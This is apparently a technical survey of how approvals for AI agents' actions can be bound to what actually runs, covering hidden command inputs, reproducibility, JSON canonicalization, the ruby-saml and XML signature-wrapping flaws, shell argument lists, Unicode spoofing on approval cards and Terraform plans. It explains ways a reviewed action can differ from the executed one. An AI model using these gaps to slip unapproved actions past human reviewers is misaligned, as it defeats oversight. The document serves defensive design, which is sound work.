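The shell first has to find the two programs. It goes through the folders in its search path in order and runs the first program it finds with the right name. On a machine with two copies of Python, it may take `pip` from one and `pytest` from the other, and then the tests can't import the packages `pip` just installed.

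The working directory determines which `requirements.txt` the command reads. If the agent moved to another folder earlier, the command installs a different project's packages. Environment variables have less visible effects. One can direct `pip` to a different package server. Another often sets which database the tests use, so tests that empty their database afterwards may empty a practice copy or the real one.

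The shell also rewrites some commands before it runs them. In `rm *.log`, it replaces the wildcard with the names of all matching files, so the reviewer doesn't see the list that `rm` receives. The list can depend on the locale. With some shells and language settings, `rm [a-z]*` deletes only files whose names start with a lowercase letter, and with others it also deletes some that start with a capital.

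Program versions and file contents affect a command's result as much as they affect a build's. Even the existence of a folder can change what a command does, as with the missing folders in Horowitz and Heer's photo script.

For example, `find . -mtime +30 -delete` depends on the clock because it deletes files last changed more than 30 days ago. Tests that use random data can pass once and fail the next time. A test fails if another process is already using the network port it needs. The package server's reply determines which versions `pip` installs.

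Earlier commands affect most of these inputs, as the installation does for the tests. *TVCACHE* (2026) describes a system that saves the results of agents' tool calls during training to avoid running the same call twice. It reuses a result only if the sandbox is in exactly the same state as before, because the output can depend on every earlier change.

People who rerun old terminal sessions often discover such inputs through error messages. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark made from recordings of real sessions, used an AI agent to guess the environment behind each recording and run the commands in it. When a library was missing, a variable had no value or the shell didn't recognise a command, the agent repaired the environment and tried again. This produced working environments for 5,035 tasks, but they may differ from the originals.

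### Pinning an installation and a test run

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) shows that if `requirements.txt` contains only `pandas`, the name of a data analysis package, `pip` installs six packages, because pandas depends on others, such as numpy. Without further instructions, `pip` normally picks the newest compatible version of each, so the same command can install different software next month.

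Programmers have three common ways to prevent this. A lockfile lists all six packages with their exact versions and, in stricter formats, the digest of each download. A container image is a stored set of files that includes the operating system's programs and libraries. If the team refers to the image by its digest rather than by a name such as "latest", it gets the same files every time. The team can also block the network, but only after installing the packages or storing their files in the image, because otherwise `pip` has nothing to install.

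| Input | Fixed by a lockfile? | Fixed by an image named by digest? | Fixed by a blocked network? | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search path | No | Default only | No | Changes the harness makes when it starts the container |
| Working directory | No | Default only | No | An earlier change of folder |
| Environment variables | No | Defaults only | No | Values that the harness adds, such as passwords |
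| Wildcard expansion | No | For files in the image | No | Project files and files that earlier commands created |
| Locale | No | Default only | No | A setting that the harness adds |
| Program versions | Python packages | Other programs | No | The Linux kernel, which a container shares with its machine |
| File contents | Installed packages | Files in the image | No | Project files, unless a Git commit fixes them |
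| Clock | No | No | No | The date and time |
| Randomness | No | No | No | Every random number without a fixed starting value |
| Concurrent processes | No | No | No | The order in which processes run, and how fast |
| Network replies | Downloaded packages | No | Yes, by removing them | Nothing, but tests that need a server fail |

A harness can also record the working folder, the environment variables and the Git commit. The main inputs left are then the clock, randomness, the order in which processes run and the kernel. *QuoteBench* (2026), a test of how well models write shell commands, already controls some inputs by rerunning the models' commands in a pinned container with few environment variables and no network.

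An image contains only files, so it doesn't include a server that an earlier command left running. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests how agents continue unfinished work, therefore saves the running processes together with the files.

The team also has to keep the image itself, not just the Dockerfile (the instructions for building it). *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) took 5,298 Dockerfiles that had produced an image in 2023 and tried them again less than two years later. Only 72% still worked, a much lower share than *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* found for old Nix packages. None of the new images had the same digest as the original. Of the 1,096 pairs of images whose software could be compared, only 70 had the same version of every package.

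Dockerfiles that followed the usual advice, such as naming exact package versions, did only slightly better. Malka and colleagues suspect that other changes, such as those in the base image a Dockerfile builds on, mattered more. Naming one package's exact version does little if the versions of the packages it depends on can still change.

### Controlling the clock and the order of processes

A program requests the time, random numbers and lists of files from the operating system. DetTrace, the system in Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues (2020), *Reproducible Containers*, intercepts these requests and returns the same answers on every run. Its clock counts the program's requests for the time, its random numbers come from a fixed starting value, and its file lists are in alphabetical order. Processes can compute in parallel, but they take turns making requests in a fixed order, and the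 threads within one process run one at a time. The result then depends only on the container's settings and its files at the start.

Navarro Leija and colleagues tried this on 15,761 Debian packages from 2013, before the Reproducible Builds project began its repairs. They built each package twice and changed the time, locale, search path, environment variables and number of processors between builds. Without DetTrace, 24% of the packages came out the same both times, even after the researchers removed timestamps. With DetTrace, 12,130 packages (77%) built successfully, and all of them came out the same both times.

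The other 23% failed or took longer than two hours. The most common cause of failure, in 876 Java packages, was a thread that waits by repeatedly checking something. DetTrace switches threads only when the running one makes a request to the operating system, so such a thread waits forever. Another 302 packages failed because they used sockets, which programs use to communicate over a network. DetTrace doesn't support sockets, so `pip` couldn't download anything under it, and any test that starts a web server on the same machine would fail.

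Builds took 3.49 times as long on average under DetTrace. Programs that mostly calculate slowed down less, and one that compares genetic sequences slowed by less than 2%. Training a neural network on 16 processor cores was 12 to 17 times slower, because DetTrace ran the threads one after another. A team could accept a test run that takes three times as long to avoid a serious accident, but probably wouldn't accept that slowdown for every command an agent runs in a day.

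The researchers then rebuilt 1,000 of the packages on a machine with a different processor and a newer version of Linux. All of them matched, but only after one more repair, because the two machines reported different sizes for folders with identical contents. This had never happened in the earlier tests. Recording every input is difficult in general because an input that never varies on one's own machines is easy to overlook. DetTrace also can't intercept every processor instruction whose result may vary, so it hides some and relies on programs not to use them.

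During a program's first run, a record-and-replay debugger records everything the program receives from outside, including clock readings and random numbers, without changing it. During a replay, the debugger supplies the same values at the same points, so the program repeats its earlier behaviour. Programmers use this to study bugs that appear only once in many runs. Navarro Leija and colleagues tried rr, a record-and-replay debugger from Mozilla, on 81 package builds. It crashed on 46 because of a known bug, and the other 35 took 5.8 times as long on average with rr as without it.

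Some virtual machines go further and control a whole simulated computer, including the operating system. *Literate Tracing* (2025) uses one, QEMU, to record and replay runs of the Linux kernel when documenting parts of it, because the kernel reacts to timer signals that arrive at slightly different moments in each run. Such recordings are often large and generally become useless once the code changes. *Reproducible Execution of POSIX Programs with DiOS* (Ročkai, Baranová and colleagues, 2019) instead presents a small operating system for checking programs. Given the same inputs, a program on it executes the same instructions in the same order, even if it has several threads.

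### Replies from other machines

None of these methods controls a remote service. DetTrace refuses the connection, and a debugger replays the old reply without contacting the service. If the original run sent an email, the replay doesn't send it again. A recording therefore helps show what a command did, but it can't guarantee what the command will do the next time it runs outside a replay.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that many websites vary their replies on purpose. They show different versions of a page to different visitors, adapt it to the user, or limit the number of requests. A command that reads such a page has an input that only the website's owner could fix in advance.

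Package downloads are an exception, because the right reply never needs to change and a lockfile can contain its digest. Nobody can record a digest in advance for replies that are useful because they change, such as tomorrow's exchange rate or a customer's next order.

### When the model varies

An agent may propose different commands for the same task. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, had an agent attempt 150 programming tasks eight times each, always from the same starting state and without network access. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks, never on 28, and had mixed results on the other 45. Most of the variation in results presumably came from the model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) isolates the model's share of the variation by giving agents ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input.

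This variation rarely matters for an approval. An agent might propose `rm -r build` one day and `make clean` another. If it proposes `rm -r build`, the reviewer judges that command, and the harness runs the same text without calling the model again. A patch likewise contains the same edits however the model arrived at them. The variation does matter if the reviewer approves only a goal, such as "deploy the new version", and the model writes the commands afterwards.

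Audits are also easier if the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation. After an accident, an investigator may want to know whether the model would issue the harmful command again, or whether a log really came from the model named in it.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, for two reasons. First, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program around it normally draws one at random. Fixing the starting value for the random draws, or always taking the most likely token, removes this randomness. Second, *CoRun* (2026) reports that the output can differ even with the same settings and starting value, mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch.

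*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how other people's requests can affect the result. Requests are processed in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, the order can change the sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one is chosen, and all the text that follows may be different.

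Engineers know how to prevent this. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published calculation routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these gave identical output in 1,000 runs of a small open model, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, now include such routines.

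Newer methods try to reduce the overhead. CoRun and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the shape of the calculation fixed, so that the standard routines always add numbers in the same order. LLM-42 generates text the fast way, checks it, and redoes the parts that don't match. *Vosti* (2026) warns that the routines aren't enough by themselves, because the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier calculations can also change their inputs.

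An outside auditor usually can't apply any of this to a commercial model. The "exact" replay in *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' runs, needs the same model weights, container image and data, so the auditor needs either an open model or the provider's help. Even then, the replay guarantees identical output only if the original run was deterministic.

The agent's tools also have to give the same replies each time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, which uses stored replies. The agent may make a call that has no stored reply, so the auditor must decide in advance how to handle such calls.

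### Projects that agents write

An agent that writes a whole project also writes the list of packages the project needs. If that list is incomplete, the project depends on whatever else is on the machine. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini for 100 projects each and ran them on clean machines with only the declared packages. Of the 300 projects, 68.3% worked at the first attempt (89.2% of those in Python, 61.9% in JavaScript and 44.0% in Java). Most failures came from mistakes in the code rather than missing packages, so the lists were complete enough to run the program more often than these rates suggest.

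The 2026 study by Vangala and Malik separates the two better. The same three agents each wrote 50 programs in four languages and were told to declare the exact version of every package, including indirect ones. The researchers ran each program in a clean container and returned any error message to the agent, up to ten times.

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first attempt | 86% | 96% | 18% | 36% |
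| Claude Code, after repairs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini, first attempt | 32% | 84% | – | 80% |
| Gemini, after repairs | 100% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

Codex's success rate was at first 88% in Python and JavaScript and 44% in C++. Of Claude Code's 32 failures in C++, 28 occurred because it had treated a missing system library as already installed. Claude Code fixed all 28 once it was given the error. Running a program in a clean container therefore reveals most missing inputs quickly. A developer's own machine probably has the library, so the program would have run there without an error.

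A program can work even when the agent's list of the packages it needs is incomplete. In JavaScript, about 62% of the packages that a program loaded were missing from the agent's original list because they were dependencies of other packages. A lockfile made after installation would record them, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's list sees fewer than half of the packages that the program will load.

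The study also shows that the model's variation can affect approvals. Claude Code did every task three times in separate conversations, and the three lists of packages were never the same. In JavaScript, the lists for one task typically had no packages in common. If a security team approves the packages in one version and a developer then asks the agent to write the program again, the team can infer little about the new version from that approval. The remedy is to save the approved version and build from it.

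### Recorded commands run again

To continue an agent's work from the middle, Shen and colleagues first had to recreate the state of its machine. They started a fresh container without a network and ran the agent's recorded commands in order. They checked each command against the original run, comparing what it printed, whether it reported an error, and which files had changed outside caches and logs. They ignored values known to vary, such as times and temporary file names. Of 94 recorded runs, 70 (74%) repeated exactly from beginning to end.

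The agent's runs averaged 61 steps. If mismatches were equally likely at every step, a 74% success rate over a run of that length would mean that about 99.5% of steps repeat. The researchers trace the failures to commands that printed values that vary between runs. A difference in printed output isn't a lasting change, so the share of runs whose effects repeated may be higher than 74%. But the tasks were repairs to well-known Python projects, for which other researchers had already prepared working containers, and few users' machines are as orderly.

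In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14,603 coding sessions by real users from June and July 2026 and tried to reconstruct the files and software that selected users had at the start. They then reran the agent's tool calls, and a language model scored how closely each result matched the recorded one, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.9175, after the researchers had repaired the environment where matches were poor and tried again. The score measures how similar the outputs were, so it doesn't mean that 92% of the commands had the same effects. It shows how well one can guess inputs that nobody recorded, which is harder than repeating a command whose inputs are known.

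Repetition can be exact in a simulated setting. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports 144 checks in which five restored copies of a saved state all had the right digest. The paper also notes that such a check can't detect anything the saved state leaves out.

Nobody appears to have published the figure that would settle the dispute, which is the share of real agents' commands whose effects repeat when every input that can be fixed is held constant. To measure it, researchers would have to record a large sample of commands from ordinary users together with their files, variables and program versions, run each command several times with a controlled clock and fixed random numbers, and compare the lasting changes instead of the printed output. They would also have to count the commands that can't run without a live service, because leaving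 those out would greatly overstate the share.

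## Whether two programs read the approved action the same way

A system can compare the approved action with the one about to run even when nobody can list every input of the command. The comparison works only if the records of both actions use the same notation and the program that checks a record reads it the same way as the program that acts on it.

When two programs write the same action differently, the system refuses an action that the user approved, which is a nuisance, but when they interpret it differently, the system may carry out an action that nobody approved. Engineers have dealt with both problems since about 2000, mostly in web servers and login systems, and approval systems for agents now depend on the same techniques.

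### One action with two digests

Agents usually send tool calls as JSON, a text format that lists names and values between curly brackets. Two programs might write the same call like this:

```
{"tool": "delete", "path": "/work/shop/logs/old.txt", "retries": 3.0}
{"path":"/work/shop/logs/old.txt","retries":3,"tool":"delete"}
```

A program that reads JSON normally gets the same call from both lines, because the order of the names has no meaning and 3.0 equals 3. But the bytes differ, so the two lines have unrelated digests. Moving `"tool"` from the front to the end would be enough to change the digest. According to *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019), a blog post by the security consultancy Latacora, every JSON object can be written as bytes in infinitely many ways, because a writer can add spaces, reorder names, replace characters with codes and write numbers differently.

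An approval system therefore canonicalizes the action before hashing it:

**digest = H(C(action))**

Here *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and *C* rewrites the action in its canonical form. Ideally, *C*(*a*) = *C*(*b*) exactly when *a* and *b* are the same action. The system refuses approved actions if *C* preserves a difference that doesn't matter. If *C* removes a difference that matters, an approval for one action also fits another. Sharma and colleagues saw this risk in careless rules for comparing rebuilt packages.

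ASU, the approval protocol with the phone, takes its canonical form from *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, also known as RFC 8785. Its rules are short:

1. Reject an object that contains the same name twice, text that isn't valid Unicode, and values such as infinity that JSON doesn't allow.
2. Remove all spaces between names, values and punctuation.
3. Write every number as JavaScript does, so that 4.50 becomes `4.5` and 2e-3 becomes `0.002`.
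4. Write control characters, quotation marks and backslashes in strings in one fixed way, and leave all other characters as they are.
5. Sort the names in every object, including objects inside other objects, by the characters' numeric codes and not by the local alphabet. Keep lists in their original order, because the order of a list can matter.
6. Store the result as UTF-8, the usual way of turning text into bytes.

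With these rules, both of the lines above become the second one and have the same digest.

The third rule can give two different actions the same digest, because JavaScript stores numbers in a 64-bit format that can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³ (9,007,199,254,740,992). JavaScript rounds the next whole number, which ends in 993, down to the one ending in 992. If a database identifies two customers by these numbers, a program that reads them in this format computes the same digest for deleting either customer. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such long numbers as strings, which keep every digit.

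### File names and characters

This problem arose with file names before it arose with signed messages. A Microsoft security bulletin (2000) explains that one file can have a full name, a short name that depends on the current folder, and a name that goes up through parent folders and down again. The system has to resolve them all to one canonical name before it can decide who may open the file.

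For certain malformed web addresses, Microsoft's web server, IIS, found the correct file but treated it as if it were in a different folder. It then applied the permissions of a folder higher up, which could allow more access. The flaw affected only certain kinds of file, and Microsoft released a patch in August 2000. In a later bulletin, it said the same patch also fixed a more serious flaw that had let outsiders reach files outside the website's folders, including operating system commands.

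Character encodings caused similar trouble. UTF-8 has one valid byte sequence for each character, but some decoders also accepted longer, invalid sequences. A web server could search a request for forbidden text, find none, and then pass the request to a decoder that turned an invalid sequence into that text. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) reports that a virus attacked web servers this way in 2001. According to a coding guide by SEI, a software research institute, a change to the Unicode standard addressed the problem by forbidding decoders from interpreting the longer sequences.

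The server checked the request in both cases, but in one it checked the wrong folder's permissions, and in the other it checked text that was still encoded.

### Signatures on part of a document

XML is a text format in which labelled parts, called elements, can contain other elements. Many organisations use it for single sign-on, where an employee logs in once and can then use many websites. The organisation's login service sends each website a signed statement of who the employee is, usually through the employee's browser. The website has to check the signature because the employee could otherwise change the name in the statement.

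Older signature formats compute one digest of the whole document and append the signature. An XML signature can instead cover a single element, which it identifies by a label. The signature stays valid if the element moves within the document or to another one, which is useful when several companies process a document in turn.

But an element's meaning also depends on its position. McIntosh and Austel (2005) pointed out in *XML Signature Element Wrapping Attacks and Countermeasures* that typical signatures protect an element's name and contents but not its position. The program that checks the signature finds the labelled element wherever it is and confirms that it is intact, but the program that acts on the message may take a different, unsigned element from the usual position. This kind of flaw is called XML signature wrapping.

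McIntosh and Austel proposed that the receiver should require a signature on the element at the position from which the application reads. This doesn't work for optional elements, because a receiver that finds nothing in the usual position assumes that the sender left the element out. The signature on an optional element therefore also has to cover its position. McIntosh and Austel noted that the attacks may seem obvious to security experts once explained, but that the people who write such systems often aren't experts.

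Seven years later, the flaw was still common. In *On Breaking SAML* (2012), Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues examined 14 systems that use SAML, the XML format for these login statements. They found serious wrapping flaws in 11, including products from Salesforce and IBM. With one signed statement, even an expired one, an attacker could impersonate other users. Encrypting the connection didn't prevent this, because an attacker could get a signed statement by registering as an ordinary customer. The researchers reported all the flaws and helped fix many of them.

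They also explained why the flaw kept recurring. A website that accepts SAML logins contains one component that checks signatures and another that uses the statement. Each reads the document separately, and usually the first tells the second only whether the signature is valid. If *b* stands for the bytes of a message, then:

**checked content = r₁(b)**

**content acted on = r₂(b)**

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are how the two components read the message. A valid signature shows that what the first component read is genuine. It protects the website only if *r*₁(*b*) = *r*₂(*b*), and the second component can't tell whether this is true from a yes-or-no answer. Parser disagreement occurs when two programs read the same bytes as different content.

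Two programs can read the same text differently because of something as small as an XML comment, a note that programs should ignore. In 2018, the security researcher Kelby Ludwig found that many single sign-on systems using SAML, an XML-based standard, handled a comment inside a user's name inconsistently. The usual canonical form removes comments, so the signature check covered the whole name. The application treated the comment as a break in the text and used only the part before it, which could be another user's name. Latacora reports that almost every SAML implementation had this flaw, and calls canonicalization a "quagmire and vulnerability magnet".

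### The ruby-saml flaws of 2025

Websites written in Ruby can use a free library, ruby-saml, to accept SAML logins. When GitHub was considering adopting it in 2024, it invited outside researchers to look for flaws. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* reports that one of them, ahacker1, and a GitHub employee both noticed that the library used two different XML parsers while checking a single signature.

SAML signatures work in two stages. The login service computes a digest of the statement about the user, puts the digest in a small block, and signs only the block. A website has to check that the digest matches the statement, that the signature matches the block, and that the digest it used came from the signed block.

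The library did the first two checks but not the third. It read the signed block with one parser and the digest with the other, and in some documents the two parsers found different signatures. The signature was then valid for its block and the digest matched the statement, but the digest did not come from the signed block. Anyone with one valid signature from an organisation could therefore log in as any of its users.

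The repair took four months, from the first report on 4 November 2024 to the release of a fixed version, 1.18.0, on 12 March 2025. Eight days after the first report, GitHub's employee found a second flaw that made the planned defence against the first useless. GitHub Security Lab notes that both flaws had practically the same cause, so it made sense to fix them together. The maintainer and ahacker1 considered removing one of the parsers, but this would have broken other software that relied on the library.

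GitHub argues that the library would have been secure in this case, even with two parsers, if it had taken the digest from the signed block. It had already extracted that block to check its signature, but it looked for the digest again with the other parser.

More problems with older versions became public in December 2025. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025), an entry in a database of known flaws, the fix for one of the two flaws was incomplete in versions up to 1.12.4. An attacker could still exploit the disagreement between the parsers in those versions, but not in version 1.18.0.

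Averlon's *CVE-2025-66568* describes a different failure in the same versions. ruby-saml relied on libxml2, a widely used library, to canonicalize XML. Given an invalid document, libxml2 could return an empty string, and ruby-saml computed the digest of that string instead of treating it as an error. That digest is always the same, so a match proved nothing about the document. Version 1.18.0 fixes this too. SimpleSAMLphp's *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025) reports that a bug in libxml2 also let attackers fabricate logins for websites written in PHP, and recommends updating.

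Nobody knows how often attackers used any of this, because GitHub found no reliable way to tell from a website's records. The empty string is perhaps the most useful of these cases for designers of approval systems, because it is easy to guard against. A gateway that can't canonicalize an action should refuse it. RFC 8785 requires this when text or numbers are invalid, and the program must stop with an error.

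### Better canonical forms or exact bytes

Because of this history, some engineers want simpler canonical forms, and others want to avoid canonicalization by signing the exact bytes of a message.

Rundgren and colleagues belong to the first group. They recall that XML signatures often failed because people interpreted the complicated rules for canonical XML differently. They argue that JSON should largely avoid this because it lacks namespaces, which let XML documents combine labels from several sources, and default values, which a parser may fill in. Their rules also reuse JavaScript's way of writing numbers and text, which most browsers already implement. In their view, the main advantage is that a signed JSON object is still a JSON object, so people and programs can read and log it as before.

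This makes it more likely that two programs write the same canonical form, but the ruby-saml flaws came from how programs read messages. A program has to parse a message before canonicalizing it, so the parser handles unverified data. JSON parsers can also differ. If an object contains the same name twice, some use the first value and others the last, which is why RFC 8785 bans such objects. In 2023, the developers of in-toto, a system that keeps signed records of how software was built, reported an outside audit's finding that differences in JSON parsing can make one signature valid for different contents. The auditors classed the finding as informational, so they apparently didn't consider it an urgent danger.

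Latacora gives the opposite advice, which is to write the message in any form, sign exactly those bytes, and attach the signature on the outside. The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), a format for signed data of any kind, works this way and avoids canonicalization on purpose. It signs the content together with its type, such as "plain text", so that nobody can pass off one kind of signed document as another:

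**signature = Sign(PAE(type, content))**

PAE joins the two parts and puts the length of each in front of it. For the type `text/plain` and the content `hello`, it gives `DSSEv1 10 text/plain 5 hello`. The lengths show where each part ends. An early signing format for Amazon's cloud services joined the names and values of a request with nothing between them. Two different requests could then have the same signature, because "ab" followed by "c" looks the same as "a" followed by "bc". Amazon's later format signs the raw bytes of the message body.

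The receiver of a DSSE message checks the signature first, then parses the same bytes and uses nothing else. Each method has its price, including two compromises that Latacora also discusses:

| Method | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Canonicalize the message, then sign it | Every program has to apply the same rules, and the parser handles unverified data |
| Sign the exact bytes, as in DSSE | Any reformatting breaks the signature, and the content usually has to be decoded before people can read it |
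| Put a copy of the signed bytes inside the readable message | The message is about twice as large, and the receiver has to check that the two copies agree |
| Use a simpler format than JSON | This suits only a small, predictable set of values |

Signing formats differ on whether to canonicalize content. Google Summer of Code's *in-toto*, a summary of a student project, says in-toto had to switch to DSSE because its old format required canonicalization, "which should be avoided for security reasons". IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft format for signed records, canonicalizes the content before signing it.

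Signing exact bytes can give two equivalent requests different signatures. Latacora says this seldom matters for requests to online services. It need not matter much for approvals either. If a gateway executes the stored description, as ASU's does, nobody has to produce the same text again.

Canonicalization is still useful when the system has to recognise a repeated request, as Faramesh does with its three versions of one email, or when an auditor wants to recompute the digest from a separate record. For the approval itself, using the exact bytes seems safer because there are fewer rules to get wrong.

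Two programs can still interpret the same stored bytes differently. One program turns the bytes into the text on the user's screen, and another turns them into an action. If they use different parsers, the action that runs may differ from the one the user approved. The safest design parses the bytes once and gives both programs the result, much as ruby-saml should have used the block it had already checked.

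### Shell commands as lists

Shell commands are unusually easy to misread because each one is a small program in the shell's language. The command `rm old log.txt` deletes two files, `old` and `log.txt`, because the shell splits the line at the spaces. To delete a single file called `old log.txt`, the user has to put the name in quotation marks.

Different shells also have different rules. Suppose the variable `f` contains the text `old log.txt`. With normal settings, `rm $f` tries to delete two files in the shell bash, `old` and `log.txt`, but only one in zsh. A checker that follows one shell's rules can therefore misread a command run in the other. Even a rule such as "allow every command that begins with `npm test`" requires the harness to split the input into commands exactly as the shell will.

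It is safer to bind the approval to a list of arguments. The harness passes `["rm", "old log.txt"]` directly to the operating system, which starts `rm` with one file name. No shell reads the list, so nothing can split or expand the name. Kodathala and colleagues' ASU treats shell commands as lists rather than strings, and OpenClaw does the same for its standing permissions.

Wildcards, variables and operators such as `&&` are part of the shell's language, so a list of arguments can't replace a line that uses them directly. `make clean && make` has to become two lists, and the harness has to run the second only if the first succeeds. An agent that needs the shell's features can start a shell and pass it the whole line as one argument, but then the approval again covers a string that the shell has to interpret. On Windows, a new program receives its arguments as one line of text and splits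 the line itself, so a list gives less certainty there about how the program will read them.

A list also guarantees only what the program receives, not how the program interprets each argument. Similarly, CXI, the system that binds parsed database statements, is reliable only if its parser interprets a statement as the database does.

### Decimal numbers in Microsoft's toolkit

Tools that make payments or change settings take numbers as input, and programming languages write numbers differently. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes decimal numbers the way Python does and doesn't follow RFC 8785.

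Python writes three as `3.0` when it is stored as a decimal number, and JavaScript writes `3`. For one hundred-thousandth, Python writes `1e-05` and JavaScript writes `0.00001`. The digests differ because the text differs, even though the values are equal. Kodathala and colleagues tried five sample numbers and found that three would have a different digest in a checking program written in another language. Five numbers are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but enough to show that it isn't limited to rare values. Microsoft's developers mention the difference in their documentation.

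The result is a mismatch, so the checking program blocks an action that the user had approved. This is annoying, but it doesn't let a wrong action through. It would be much worse if two different actions had the same digest, as with the two customers whose long numbers round to the same value. A team can avoid both errors by writing an amount as a whole number of cents, or as a string with an agreed number of decimal places.

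### Text that looks different from its bytes

A human reviewer sees only the characters on a screen, not the bytes or the parsed record. Unicode includes invisible characters, letters from different alphabets that look the same, and characters that change the direction of text, which are needed for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. A reviewer can therefore misread an action even when the approval matches it byte for byte.

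Some of these differences are accidental. The symbol for the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, looks like the Greek capital omega, and Latacora points out that a program can't always determine which one the writer meant. Yergeau's example is "é", which can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. RFC 8785 leaves both versions unchanged, so the name `résumé.txt` can be encoded in two ways that have different digests. Some file systems treat these as one file, but on those that treat them as two, a reviewer could receive two requests that look identical but concern different files.

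A Unicode procedure called normalization converts both versions of "é" to one and the ohm symbol to an omega. It does not merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, because they are different letters. If an approval system normalizes names, it has to use the normalized name when it acts, or it will again act on a different name from the one it checked.

Invisible characters are easier to deal with. Kodathala and colleagues built ASU's approval card to replace any character not on a list of printable ones with a visible code and to warn the user. The card replaces a long run of blank characters with a marker that gives their number, because such a run could push the important part of a command off the screen. OpenClaw's card also makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text. OpenClaw was the only one of the ten agent runtimes the researchers audited that had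 such a card.

The MCP Python SDK shows that binding and display are separate problems. It passed the audit's binding test, but when a server's message to the user contained invisible and direction-changing characters, the SDK forwarded it unchanged. The program that displays the message then determines what the user sees.

Replacing invisible characters with codes can make ordinary words harder to read in languages other than English. Persian, for example, uses an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining, and the card would show a code in its place. Look-alike letters need a different measure, because they are visible. Web browsers already show some website addresses that mix alphabets in a coded form, so that the user at least notices something unusual. An approval card could do the same for file names, email addresses and accounts.

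## Whether the world stays the same between approval and execution

An action can match its approved version byte for byte and still have effects the reviewer didn't expect, because its target may have changed since the review. Deployments and patches often have this problem. The reviewer sees a well-defined item, such as a settings file or a list of edits, but its effect depends on the servers or code it is applied to.

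### Gaps between an agent's own steps

The problem also exists between an agent's own tool calls, even when nobody reviews them. Lilienthal and Hong studied this using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. They kept 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two tool calls and examined the correct sequence of calls for each by hand. In 56 of these tasks, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it being unchanged.

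They tried three countermeasures on an agent that used GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences made little difference, probably because the requests already specified what to do. The number of plans with a gap fell from 55 to 53.

They also built a monitor that stops the agent when it is about to complete a risky pair of calls. A language model had marked these pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions. The monitor detected 25% of the gaps in the correct sequences, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.

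Merging the two calls into one tool shortened the gap the most. In the Slack tasks, the average time between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer interpreted the first result before making the second call. Merging is suitable only when the model has nothing to decide between the two calls.

With all three countermeasures, the share of runs with a gap fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% probably counts only the gaps the monitor detected, since the researchers had manually found a gap in most of the plans.

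Merging calls doesn't help when a person has to make a decision after the check and before the action, because that decision may take minutes or days. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes later work that found the same gap in ten browser agents, where a page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

### What a saved Terraform plan fixes

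Many teams manage servers, databases and networks with Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp. They describe the infrastructure they want in configuration files, and Terraform makes the necessary changes. It keeps a record of what it manages, called the state. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains how a team can review a list of changes and later apply only that list:

1. Terraform reads the current settings of everything it manages, compares them with the configuration files, and works out what to create, change or delete.
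2. It saves this list in a plan file, together with its own version, the versions of its plugins, the configuration, the input variables and the state on which the list is based.
3. The reviewer reads the list, which gives the values before and after each change. If the cloud provider can't change a setting on an existing resource, the list shows a deletion followed by a new creation.
4. Somebody passes the plan file to `terraform apply`. Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation, because it treats passing the file as the approval. It checks that the plan still matches the latest state and stops if it doesn't.
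5. Terraform makes the listed changes and saves a new state.

Some values remain unknown until execution. HashiCorp's example creates a virtual server at Amazon. The plan lists the machine type and system image, but it can't include the server's identifier, because Amazon assigns that when it creates the server. The plan marks such values "known after apply".

Sometimes a reviewer can't even tell from a plan whether a change will happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes plans that list updates Terraform never makes. When Terraform has to read some data again while applying a plan, the plan lists everything that depends on that data as a possible change. If the data turns out to be the same, Terraform makes none of those changes.

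The plan file also leaves out environment variables, which teams often use for access credentials. According to HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation*, Terraform can't automatically check whether the credentials used to apply a plan give access to the same resources as those used to create it. A team that uses different credentials for the two steps has to make sure both sets belong to the same account.

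### When Terraform refuses a plan

*Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains the two labels on a state that Terraform uses to decide whether a plan is stale. The lineage is an identifier that stays the same through a series of states, and the serial is a number that increases with each new state. Terraform applies a plan only if its lineage and serial match those of the latest state.

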